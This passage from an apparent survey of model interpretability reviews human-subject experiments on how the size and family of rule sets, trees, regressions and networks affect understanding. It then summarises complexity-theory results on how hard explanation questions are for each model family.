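In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested which kinds of size matter in rule sets. They wrote rules by hand about the meals and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people for six experiments, but kept only the 367 who did well enough on practice questions and did not take too long over any question. Participants chose a suitable meal or medicine, checked one the system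 recommended, or decided whether a change in the alien's circumstances would change the answer.

Each additional rule added about one second to the time people needed for a correct answer, while each new concept (a combination of conditions that several rules use) added about six. Going from two rules to ten therefore added 8 or 9 seconds, and going from one concept to five added about 24. The effect of the number of rules was statistically reliable in only one of the two settings. This was medicine according to the paper's table but recipes according to its text. Repeating the same condition in several rules made little difference.

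Participants answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out each concept than when the rules used a name that the reader had to look up. This is relevant to engineered features, which also shorten a model by naming something more complicated.

None of these changes had a reliable effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty probably showed up as extra time, and they had already excluded people who struggled with the practice questions. People made more mistakes when asked about the effect of a change than when asked to apply the rules. Participants also rated the rule sets that took longer as harder to use, perhaps partly because finishing faster meant earning more per hour.

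*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study of rule sets, also reports that people answered more slowly, with much less effect on accuracy. Accuracy may even have risen slightly with the number of new concepts, and the paper suggests that these may have forced people to concentrate.

Readers are less accurate when they have to recognise the concepts themselves. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) describes an experiment in which people looked at images and selected the concepts they could see from lists of different lengths.

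| Concepts in the explanation | Median time per image | Share of the concepts present that people recognised | Model outputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |

The last column hardly changes, but the researchers, not the participants, worked out which output each person's selected concepts implied. Participants took more than twice as long with the longest list as with the shortest, and the predictions were no better. When participants could choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, only 6 per cent preferred 64. Steerling-8B, the language model from the previous section, has about 33,000 labelled concepts.

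Decision trees show a similar effect of size. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) measured how long people needed to classify cases with a tree, explain its predictions and do other tasks. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, report that the study found a clear relationship between a tree's complexity and its interpretability.

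### Trees, logistic regressions and neural networks

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared model families in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They gave 1,000 people a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network in random order. They analysed the answers of the 930 who solved a simple addition problem and confirmed that they had made a full effort. The models used invented data with two, three or five features, none with a name that could help or mislead participants.

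Each participant first worked out a model's yes-or-no output for one case, then had to say what the output would be if one feature changed. Participants saw the decision tree as a diagram. For the logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet listing what to multiply and add, and for the network they filled in a similar one for each unit.

| Model | Correct output | Correct output after a change | Both correct |
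|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Slack and colleagues count a type of model as interpretable if people do better than chance on both tasks. Trees and logistic regressions met this standard, but the networks did not, because people scored 54 per cent on the second task, which is too close to chance.

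This is a low standard. If everyone who couldn't do the first task guessed at random, a score of 77 per cent means that about 54 per cent of participants could do it, since half of the remaining 46 per cent would guess correctly. By the same estimate, about 27 per cent could work out the logistic regression's output, and 20 per cent could work out the network's. So nearly three quarters of participants may have been unable to use a logistic regression with at most five features, even with written instructions. The researchers suspect that some people didn't understand the worksheets, in which case the scores partly reflect how clear the worksheets were.

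The study also measured size by counting the operations a computer performs to reach a prediction. In a tree, each test counts as three operations and reaching the leaf adds two, so a path with five tests takes 17 operations. As the count rose, people took longer on both tasks, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees, perhaps because the regressions and networks varied less in size.

The networks were also larger than the regressions. In the worksheet the paper reproduces, a network with two features has two hidden layers of three units each and one output unit, which requires 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 multiplications. (The paper's text mentions only one hidden layer.) A logistic regression on the same two features requires two. No regression was as large as any of the networks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of family from the effect of size. Participants consistently failed on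 the largest networks, which had more than 100 operations, but Slack and colleagues had no tree or regression of that size. They say that either the number of operations or the type of model could be responsible.

The results offer weak evidence that a model's form matters. The difference between regression and network was not statistically significant when people only had to work through the calculation (64 against 60 per cent), but it was significant when they had to work out the effect of a change in the input. With a linear model, a reader can adjust the old total. This is much harder with a network, because the change can switch units on or off. The guarantees of the linear form may therefore help readers, although the network's longer calculation could also explain the gap.

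### Tables, trees and rules

Studies comparing white-box families have produced different results about which is easiest to use. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, trees and rules for credit scoring. A decision table lists combinations of conditions and the prediction for each. According to Lage and colleagues, people preferred the tables and answered more accurately with them. But Lage and colleagues also cite a 1992 study of games in which people preferred trees to tables. In a 2016 study, people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately with rule sets than with rule lists.

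A table, a tree and a set of rules can represent the same decisions, so differences like these may come more from layout than from what the model computes. A table makes it easy to look up one combination, while a tree shows which question to ask next.

Huysmans and colleagues also varied the size of the models. As the models grew, participants gave fewer correct answers, took longer and felt less confident, although the effect was weaker in parts of the study. The researchers proposed that models beyond a certain complexity are no longer useful in practice. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that the study does not report whether participants knew anything about credit, so a lack of such knowledge might explain some of their difficulty with large models.

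### A study that found no advantage for white-box families

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, question whether the labels "interpretable" and "black box" predict what people find easy to understand. They tested two types of model usually classed as interpretable and two classed as black boxes on two real tasks. One was identifying Portuguese students at risk of failing, and the other was estimating house prices in King County, Washington, to help tax inspectors decide which homes to visit. Participants took two tests, in which they predicted the model's output for a student or house and picked the feature that contributed most to an output. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confused they were. In each subject area, each test produced 160 observations for the interpretable models and 160 for the black boxes.

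The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups of models. People scored highest on both tests with black-box models. This was true with and without SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction.

One reason is that participants misread the trees. When asked to name the most important feature, they often chose the one at the top of the diagram, whether or not it was right. In the loan tree from earlier sections, for example, late payments are at the top, but a low income alone can lead to a rejection. Extra information could also confuse people, as it did with apartment prices.

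These results don't show that people could understand how the black-box models work. Bell and colleagues define explainability as how well someone can predict and understand a model's output, and they write that users can understand what a model does without understanding how it works. A person might correctly guess that a model will label a student who misses most classes as at risk without knowing anything about the model. That may be enough for a school administrator, but a regulator who needs to know whether the model ever uses a forbidden feature will have to look inside it.

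The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the two groups are equally easy to understand. The researchers selected the models for accuracy without trying to match their sizes, so the study provides little evidence about how a tree and a network of equal size would compare. It does show that people won't necessarily answer questions about a model more accurately just because it is called interpretable.

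### Why people sometimes prefer the larger model

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare pairs of trees and rule-based models and say which was easier to understand. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that the students preferred larger models for data about labour, a subject they probably knew something about, but smaller ones for data about contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that a complex model is harder to understand without background knowledge. On a familiar subject, extra steps and features may make the decision process clearer.

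Experts can react the same way. In a study by Kononenko (1993), doctors rejected the rules from a decision-tree algorithm as too short. They preferred a model that listed the weight of every feature for and against a diagnosis.

Both studies collected opinions, so neither shows that people use large models more successfully. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility, which explains much of the apparent conflict. A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. One of their example rules predicts a high quality of living in any city with at least one record made there and at least 22 companies. Anyone can apply this rule, but few people would accept it as a reason why a city is pleasant to live in.

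An experiment tested whether a rule's length affects how plausible people find it. It showed 258 people pairs of machine-learned rules and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. The paired rules were similarly general but usually differed in length. In one pair, one rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smells of anise, and the other did so if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and brown spores.

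They measured the relationship between rule length and preference with Kendall's τ, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and positive if people tend to prefer longer rules. In a second experiment, they added test questions to make sure that participants understood "and" as requiring every condition to hold, because in everyday language "friends and colleagues" can include people who are only one or the other.

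| Subject | Rule pairs | τ in the first experiment | τ with test questions about "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 0.05 | Not reported |
| Films | 32 | −0.01 | Not reported |

People never showed a significant preference for shorter rules. For cities, a misunderstanding of "and" may explain why they preferred longer ones, since that preference disappeared when they were given the test questions. For mushrooms, most of the preference remained. Fürnkranz and colleagues connect this to an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, in which 85 per cent of participants thought that a woman with a history of activism was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the added detail makes the description more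 convincing.

Plausibility is also a poor guide to a rule's reliability. In a third experiment, participants saw how many films each rule covered and what percentage it classified correctly. Their preferences correlated with the percentage (τ = 0.24) but not with the number of films (τ = −0.08), although a percentage based on 55 films is much less certain than one based on 995. A longer rule usually covers fewer cases and can fit them more closely, so ignoring the number of cases can favour long rules based on little evidence.

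These experiments used single rules, and the mushroom rules in a pair differed by at most five conditions. Someone who prefers four reasons to one wouldn't necessarily prefer a tree with thousands of leaves. But the results mean that people may rate a small model low because they doubt its reasons, rather than because they find them hard to follow.

### How much is due to family and how much to size?

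There is good evidence that a model's size affects how well people can predict its outputs. The apartment experiments varied the number of features within one family and gave people the same predictions to guess, and participants who saw the weights did much better with two features than with eight. People also became less accurate with trees as the paths got longer. With rule sets, size affected how long people took but not how accurate they were. All these models were tiny compared with many that people use in practice, so the experiments don't show at what size a model stops being understandable. Ghose and Ravindran (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle*, describe the limit for trees as a matter of opinion, which some might put at a depth of 10 and others at 15.

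The evidence about family is weaker and doesn't fit the usual labels well. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, the share of people who got both answers right fell by 18 percentage points from trees to logistic regressions, which are both white-box families. It fell by only another 10 points from logistic regressions to neural networks, even though the networks were larger. Trees may have done better partly because of the diagram, or because comparing two numbers is easier than multiplying them. The study can't show how much each of these contributed, so it can't tell us how much of the difference is due to family.

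Some differences come from neither family nor size. *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers* compares five methods for building one kind of image classifier, which matches parts of a picture with stored examples. People correctly predicted between 85 and 96 per cent of the decisions for four of the methods, but only 49 per cent for the fifth, ProtoPool. This appears to be because one stored example in ProtoPool can count towards several classes, so people can't tell from a match which class it supports.

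Neither a white-box family nor a small size reliably improved the other outcomes. Seeing a linear model's weights made people worse at spotting an error, and the number of features did not strongly affect this. People's price estimates were no better with simple, visible models than with hidden ones. How well people feel they understand a model seems to depend partly on what they already know and on whether the reasons sound right to them.

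*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a recent comparison of models, covers 16 methods and 216 datasets but uses structural measures such as tree size instead of human judgements. The stated reason is that interpretability can't be compared consistently and objectively across model families. Because the comparison has no human judgements, it neither confirms nor overturns the older findings about people.

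An experiment could separate family from size by using the exact translations described earlier to give people the same function in two forms. One group could use the network with two ReLU units and another its four-leaf tree, and both would answer the same questions about the same cases. A second pair could be the majority vote of 21 one-test trees and the equivalent single tree, which is far too large to read. If family matters most, people should do better with the single tree in both pairs. That seems very unlikely for the second pair, at least when the question is about the whole model and not a single path.

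## What has been proved about families and their members?

A theorem can cover every member of a model family, including models that nobody has built yet, while an experiment can test only the models that researchers show to people. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used theorems to check common claims such as "linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks". They measured interpretability by how much work a computer, rather than a human reader, must do to answer a question about a model. For a given kind of question, one family is more c-interpretable than another if its members require less of this work. The "c" stands for complexity, the study of how much work a problem takes.

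### Four questions about a prediction

Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal that uses a model to reject papers. An author who asks for the reason might learn that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance. Or she might learn that the model rejects every paper with more than ten pages and a font size below 11 points, whatever else is in it. Or the editor might say that only one in 20 papers that cite nothing from the journal get in. These answers belong to different questions, which the researchers define for models whose features and outputs are all 0 or 1:

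- Smallest change. How few features have to change for the output to flip?
- Smallest sufficient reason. How few feature values are enough to fix the output, whatever the other features are?
- Checking a sufficient reason. Does a given set of feature values fix the output?
- Counting completions. If some features are fixed, how many ways of filling in the others (completions) lead to an output of 1?

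A small invented model shows what the answers look like. It is a perceptron, which is a linear model with a cut-off:

output 1 if 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 4, otherwise 0

For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the total is 3 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 6, so the output is 1.

The smallest change is to flip x₁ to 0, which lowers the total to 3, below the cut-off of 4. A computer can find this without trying every combination, because each flip has a fixed effect on the total. Flipping x₁ lowers it by 3, x₂ by 2 and x₄ by 1, while flipping x₃ raises it. The computer makes the flip with the largest reduction first, then the next largest, until the total falls below the cut-off.

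The same ranking gives a smallest sufficient reason. In the worst case, all the features that aren't fixed are 0. Fixing x₁ at 1 then adds 3 to the guaranteed total, x₂ adds 2, x₄ adds 1, and x₃, which is 0 in this input, adds nothing. To reach 4 with as few features as possible, we fix the features that add the most first. Together, x₁ and x₂ guarantee 5, and no single feature is enough, so {x₁, x₂} is a smallest sufficient reason. So is {x₁, x₄}, which guarantees exactly 4.

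If only x₁ is fixed, at 1, the other three features have eight completions. The total stays below 4 only when all three are 0, so seven completions are positive. The ranking doesn't help here, because the count depends on every combination. With 60 free features there would be 2⁶⁰ completions, or about 10¹⁸.

### How computer scientists grade difficulty

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. If the steps grow with the square of the size, for example, a model twice as large takes four times as long. Each additional free feature doubles the work of trying every completion, so an algorithm that does this does not run in polynomial time.

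Some problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. Anyone can check a school timetable for clashes, but making a timetable without clashes can take a very long time. NP-complete problems are the hardest of this kind. A polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give one for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. All the hardness results in this section rely on this assumption or on similar ones.

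#P-complete problems are the counterpart for counting, such as finding out how many timetables have no clashes. They are believed to be harder still.

The results use two more labels. In a coNP-complete problem, a "no" answer is easy to check but a "yes" answer is not. For example, one completion with a different output shows that a set of values is not a sufficient reason, but showing that it is one may require checking every completion. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is harder than NP-complete and coNP-complete problems because even a proposed solution is hard to check.

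### Trees, linear models and networks

Barceló and colleagues proved the following results.

| Question | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

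The results for trees also hold for free binary decision diagrams, which are like trees except that their branches can rejoin. The multilayer networks use ReLU units.

Every question is harder to answer for networks than for trees, and every question except counting is harder for networks than for perceptrons. This agrees with the usual labels, which call networks black boxes and the other two white boxes. Neither white-box family is easier on every question, because finding a smallest sufficient reason is easier for perceptrons and counting is easier for trees.

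The reason is easier to see if we write the perceptron above as a tree. The last column lists the features on which the input (1, 1, 0, 1) differs from the path to each leaf.

| Path to the leaf | Output | Features that differ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 1 | None |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 | 1 | x₂, x₃ |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0, x₄ = 1 | 1 | x₂ |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0, x₄ = 0 | 0 | x₂, x₄ |
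| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 0 | x₁, x₂ |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 | 0 | x₁ |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | 0 | x₁, x₃, x₄ |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1 | 1 | x₁, x₃ |

Counting is now simple, because every completion ends in exactly one leaf. With x₁ = 1, the three positive leaves cover four, two and one completions, which makes seven. The smallest change is also easy to find, because it is given by the leaf with output 0 that has the fewest features in the last column.

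A sufficient reason has to rule out every leaf with output 0, so it needs at least one feature from each of the sets {x₂, x₄}, {x₁, x₂}, {x₁} and {x₁, x₃, x₄}. The smallest choices are again {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₄}. Finding the fewest items that include at least one from every set is a classic hard problem called hitting set. In a perceptron, a single ranking of the features determines which to take, but in a tree the best choice from one set depends on all the other sets.

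These results measure time relative to the size of the model as written, whether as a perceptron or a tree. A majority vote of 21 features is a perceptron with 21 weights, while the equivalent tree from an earlier section has 705,432 leaves. Counting is fast for the tree only relative to that much larger size, so translating perceptrons into trees does not make counting easy.

Networks are hard to analyze because their units can act as logic gates. For inputs of 0 and 1, max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x", and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂". The network that checked a form for two ticks contained the second gate. A network can therefore encode any puzzle with logical conditions, such as a timetable, and output 1 only if the inputs are a solution. Determining whether such a network ever outputs 1 requires determining whether the puzzle has a solution.

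Counting completions for a perceptron is easier than the table suggests if the weights are small whole numbers, because a computer can tally how many completions reach each total. In the example with x₁ = 1, one completion has a total of 3, two each have totals of 4, 5 and 6, and one has a total of 7. The tally has at most one row per possible total. Scoring systems like Rudin's, whose weights are whole numbers between −10 and 10, have at most 2,001 possible totals even with 100 features. Counting is hard only when the weights have many digits, because then almost every completion can have its own total.

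An estimate is often enough. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel point out in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) that a program can estimate the share of positive completions by testing random ones. By their formula, about 18,400 samples give a result within one percentage point of the truth with 95 per cent confidence. This works for any model, including a large neural network, and any number of features. It is little use when the true share is tiny, because sampling can't distinguish one positive completion in a billion from none. Barceló and colleagues show that for perceptrons, a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of even a tiny count, but that under standard assumptions no such algorithm exists for multilayer networks.

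### What a hardness theorem says about one model

A statement like "finding the smallest change is NP-complete for multilayer networks" is about the worst cases. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, no algorithm can answer the question in polynomial time for every network and every input. An algorithm could still be fast for most of the networks that people use.

The perceptron above shows how little we can infer from this about a particular model. Barceló and colleagues define a perceptron as a network with no hidden layers. Since max(0, x) equals x when x is 0 or 1, we can add a hidden layer of four units that compute this function and pass the features on unchanged. The network is now multilayer and so belongs to the hard family, but it computes the same outputs as before. Its smallest change is still one flip, and the ranking still finds it.

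If a question is easy for a family, it is easy for every subfamily, because an algorithm that handles the whole family also handles each part of it. It follows that a question that is hard for a subfamily is hard for the whole family. But a question that is hard for the whole family can still be easy for some subfamilies.

A single model can't be NP-complete. A model with four yes-or-no features has only 16 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. NP-completeness describes how the work grows as models get larger, so it applies only to a collection of models with no size limit. A proof that a question is easy for trees therefore covers every tree, with a limit on the work that depends on the tree's size, whereas a proof that the question is hard for networks shows only that some networks are hard, without identifying which ones.

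Later research has mostly looked for the easy cases. Many of the results come from parameterized complexity, which separates one quantity that may stay small, k, from the total size, n. If k is 5 and n is 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × n steps needs 32,000 steps, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10¹⁵. Both running times are polynomial in n if k is fixed, but only the first is practical for large models.

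### Shallow and deep networks

Barceló and colleagues used this approach to compare networks by depth. The ordinary classes don't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because all four questions are already hard for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. They therefore took k to be the number of features that may change and placed the smallest-change question in a finer hierarchy of difficulty, in which each level is believed to be harder than the one below.

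They showed that for networks with 3t + 3 layers, the question is at least as hard as level t and no harder than level 3t + 7. The question is therefore at level 10 or below for networks with 6 layers (t = 1), and at level 11 or above for networks with 36 layers (t = 11). Assuming that the levels really differ, networks with 6 layers are strictly more c-interpretable than networks with 36.

The theorem is the first formal support for the idea that depth makes networks harder to explain, but it doesn't establish a difference between 6 layers and 7, or even between 6 and 20. It covers only one question and only networks whose weights don't have too many digits. Like the other results, it compares the hardest members at each depth. The network with a hidden layer that passes its inputs on could have 36 such layers and still be as easy to explain as the original perceptron.

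### Ensembles: the number of models and their size

Using fewer or smaller models makes an ensemble simpler. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, examined both options for ensembles that decide by majority or weighted vote.

| Question | One tree | A fixed number of trees | Any number of trees | Few linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete with two |
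| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete with two |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete with five |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete with one |

A computer can handle a few trees by going through every combination of one leaf from each tree, as in the exact translation of a forest into a single tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly, but ten such trees have 10²⁰. A result for "a fixed number of trees" is therefore useful for an ensemble of three or four trees, but not for a random forest with 500.

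An ensemble of just two linear models is already hard because together they can test for an exact total. Suppose one model outputs 1 if 21x₁ + 34x₂ + 48x₃ + 59x₄ + 73x₅ is at least 107, where each x is 0 or 1, and the other outputs 1 if the same sum is at most 107. If the ensemble outputs 1 only when both models do, it outputs 1 only when the total is exactly 107, as with 34 + 73 or 48 + 59. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. A single linear model can't express this problem because it has only one cut-off.

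The puzzle is hard only if the numbers have many digits. If both models had small whole-number weights, a computer could solve it by keeping a tally of pairs of totals, much as it does for one perceptron. So even this hard family includes a large group of easy cases.

An ensemble of very small models can still be hard to analyze if the number of models can grow. Suppose m small trees each vote 1 if they find a particular forbidden combination of three feature values, and m − 1 further trees always vote 1. If even one of the first m trees votes 1, the total is at least m votes out of 2m − 1, which is a majority. The ensemble therefore outputs 0 only if an input avoids all the forbidden combinations. Deciding whether such an input exists is a standard NP-complete problem, even though each tree has at most three tests and four leaves and can be read in seconds.

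Black-box families don't show the same gap between one model and many. An ensemble of neural networks is no harder, by these broad measures, than a single network, because a computer can quickly combine the networks into one larger network that gives the same outputs.

### Rules, and the limits that make them easy

White-box families can be hard in the same way. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) studied trees, rule sets, rule lists and ensembles of each. They considered 2,304 combinations of model, question and size limit, and found that most of the questions were hard in general.

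For a single tree, a computer can find a minimal sufficient reason in polynomial time by removing redundant conditions from a path. For rule sets and rule lists, even finding a minimal reason is hard, and it stays hard if no rule has more than a few conditions. This is because a rule set can contain one short rule for each of the forbidden combinations above, and checking whether any input avoids all the rules is then the same puzzle. So collections of short if-then rules, which look like the most readable family, are harder to explain correctly than trees.

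The number of rules in a rule set matters more than their length. If there are few rules, all the questions become manageable, even if each rule is long. For trees, Ordyniak and colleagues show that the smallest sufficient reason is practical to find if only a few leaves predict one of the outputs. For example, a tree that flags fraud might have 1,000 leaves, of which only five predict fraud.

Limiting the length of the explanation helps less consistently. A computer can check whether changing at most k features flips the output by trying every set of up to k features. This takes one run of the model per set, whatever the model's family. With 100 features, there are 5,050 sets of one or two features, so a computer can check even a large neural network quickly. There are about 79 million sets of up to five features, and checking them all is feasible only if the model is fast.

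Looking for a sufficient reason of at most k features doesn't get easier in the same way, because each candidate has to hold whatever values the remaining features take. In a tree, each check is quick, so with 30 features a computer can go through all 4,060 sets of three. In a rule set, a forest or a network, even a single check can be too hard. The same model may therefore provide a reliable answer to an applicant who asks what she could change, but not to one who asks what settled her case.

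### Additive models: the inputs matter too

In the results so far, every feature is 0 or 1. This simplification doesn't change how hard the questions are for trees, forests and networks. It makes a great difference for additive models, according to *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025). The paper compares features that take a few listed values, any whole number in a wide range, or continuous values. The table leaves out the whole-number case, which mostly resembles the continuous one.

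| Question | Few listed values, any functions | Continuous, smooth curves | Continuous, networks or boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | At least as hard as coNP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
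| Does a feature ever matter? | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |

Most of these questions depend on the highest and lowest values each feature's function can take. Once a computer has found these values, it can rank the features as it does for a perceptron. If income comes in five bands, the computer only has to evaluate the income function five times. If income is continuous and the function is a smooth curve made of simple pieces, a formula gives the highest and lowest values.

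If the function is a neural network, finding its lowest point can be hard even if it has only one input. Take g(x) = 2max(0, x) − 4max(0, x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the output of g back into g produces two peaks, and each further repetition doubles their number. A network with 20 such layers has only 40 units but 524,288 peaks, so a plot of it at 1,000 points will be misleading. Training is unlikely to produce this function, but the example shows that the charts of an additive model are reliable only if its functions are reasonably smooth.

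The last question in the table shows the opposite pattern. Suppose a model outputs 1 if 10x₁ + 10x₂ + 3x₃ is at least 10. If every feature is 0 or 1, x₃ never matters, because the other two contribute 0, 10 or 20, and adding 3 never takes the total across the cut-off. To find this out, a computer must check whether the other features can bring the total to at least 7 but less than 10, which is a subset-sum problem again. If x₁ can be any number between 0 and 1, it can contribute 8, and then x₃ decides the outcome if x₂ is 0. With continuous features and smooth curves, a computer only has to check whether a feature contributes anything.

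Bassan and colleagues draw two practical lessons. Dividing continuous features into bands makes most of the questions easy, and many people who build additive models already do this. If the features have few values, rounding the weights lets a computer count completions by keeping a tally. Both steps change the model, so the answers apply only to the simplified version, and somebody should check that its predictions are still good enough.

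They also found that applying a cut-off to a model's score can make a question harder to compute. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, is easy to compute for the score of an additive model with smooth curves, because each function can be treated separately. Computing SHAP is #P-complete for the yes-or-no decision that the cut-off produces from that score.

### Reasons that usually hold

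A sufficient reason has to hold for every completion, however unlikely, so it can be very long. Subercaseaux and colleagues give the example of a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no features, in which the first has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the cut-off is 1,250. If every feature is 1, any sufficient reason must include the first feature and at least 250 others. But if only the first is fixed and coin flips decide the rest, the output is still 1 with a probability of more than 99.9999 per cent, so for most purposes the first feature is enough to explain the output.

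Allowing a small chance of error shortens the explanation, but it can make the search harder. For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that may slightly miss the requested probability, so a request for 95 per cent might return 94.9 per cent. Earlier work had shown that even approximate versions of this problem are hard for trees. Linear models were the first family shown to have such an efficient algorithm. The result depends on treating every unfixed feature as a separate coin flip.

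In the small perceptron, with x₁ fixed at 1, seven of the eight completions are positive, or 87.5 per cent. If x₃ is also fixed at its actual value of 0, three of the four remaining completions are positive, or 75 per cent. Adding a true fact about the input has weakened the explanation. This makes the problem awkward, because a program can't assume that if a set of features falls short of a required percentage, every smaller set inside it does too.

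*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that this difficulty disappears if the question is about the model as a whole. The test takes a random input, keeps the values of some chosen features, draws the others again and checks whether the output stays the same. For the perceptron, keeping x₁ preserves the output 78.1 per cent of the time on average, and keeping both x₁ and x₃ raises this to 81.3 per cent. Keeping another feature can lower the probability of preserving the output for a single input, but it never lowers the average over all inputs. A simple algorithm that starts with all the features and drops the least useful one at each step therefore always ends with a set from which no more can be dropped.

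For trees with independent features, this takes polynomial time, although the same task for a single prediction is NP-hard. If a fixed set of recorded cases replaces the set of all possible inputs, the whole-model version is easy for every family, including neural networks, because the algorithm only runs the model on the recorded cases. The result therefore doesn't cover inputs that differ from those cases. The algorithm also produces one list of features that generally matter, which an applicant can't use to find out why the bank rejected her.

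*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) points out that completions can describe things that don't exist, such as an applicant who has a mortgage but has never owned or bought a home. Suppose a set of facts guarantees rejection for every real applicant, but the model would accept an impossible applicant who shares those facts. The set then doesn't count as a sufficient reason. A common remedy is to add a second model that detects unrealistic inputs so that they can be ignored, but this model often has to be more complicated than the first. The paper proves that explaining the pair is as hard as explaining the harder of the two models. In its example, a decision tree distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and a neural network detects whether an image shows either digit. Finding a minimal sufficient reason is easy for the tree alone but NP-hard for the pair.

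### Is any family easy for every question?

Each result above concerns a question that researchers chose in advance. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) studies languages in which users can write their own questions about a model. FOIL, an older language of this kind, can combine phrases such as "for every input" and "there is an input" without limit. The paper shows that FOIL can express questions about decision trees at every level of an endless hierarchy that begins with NP-complete and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems. So no family that includes all decision trees is easy for every question. FOIL also can't express "smallest sufficient reason", because it can't compare how many features two reasons contain.

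The new language, EXPLAINER, can make this comparison but restricts how users combine phrases. Answering any question in it takes only a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions. This search problem is NP-complete, but modern solvers are often fast in practice, and researchers already use them to explain tree-based models. An NP-complete entry in the tables above is therefore often less of an obstacle than it seems.

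The guarantee holds for any family in which a computer can quickly check whether all completions of a partly filled-in input have the same output. This is almost the same as checking a sufficient reason. Trees and perceptrons meet the condition, by the results of 2020. Rule sets, large forests and multilayer networks don't, unless the standard assumptions about computational complexity are wrong. This division is close to the usual one between white-box and black-box families, except that rule sets are usually considered white-box but fail the condition.

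### Easy for a computer, hard for a person

One objection is that these results don't show what people can understand. A computer can find the smallest change in a tree with a million leaves almost instantly, but no person can read the tree. In the experiments described earlier, many participants couldn't work out the output of a logistic regression with at most five features, although three of the four questions are easy for its family. A list of six short rules belongs to a hard family, but most people could use it without trouble.

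Barceló and colleagues largely accept the objection. They don't claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and they note that most definitions tie it to people and their subjective judgement. They present their work as a test of whether a formal measure agrees with common opinion about the families. They also acknowledge that their analysis covers only worst cases, that it considers explanations of single predictions and not of whole models, and that its conclusions depend on which questions one chooses.

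Making an ensemble easier for a computer to explain can make it harder for a person to follow a prediction through one of its trees. In their paper on ensembles, Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones because a computer can explain the deep ones more efficiently. But people became less accurate as the paths through a tree got longer.

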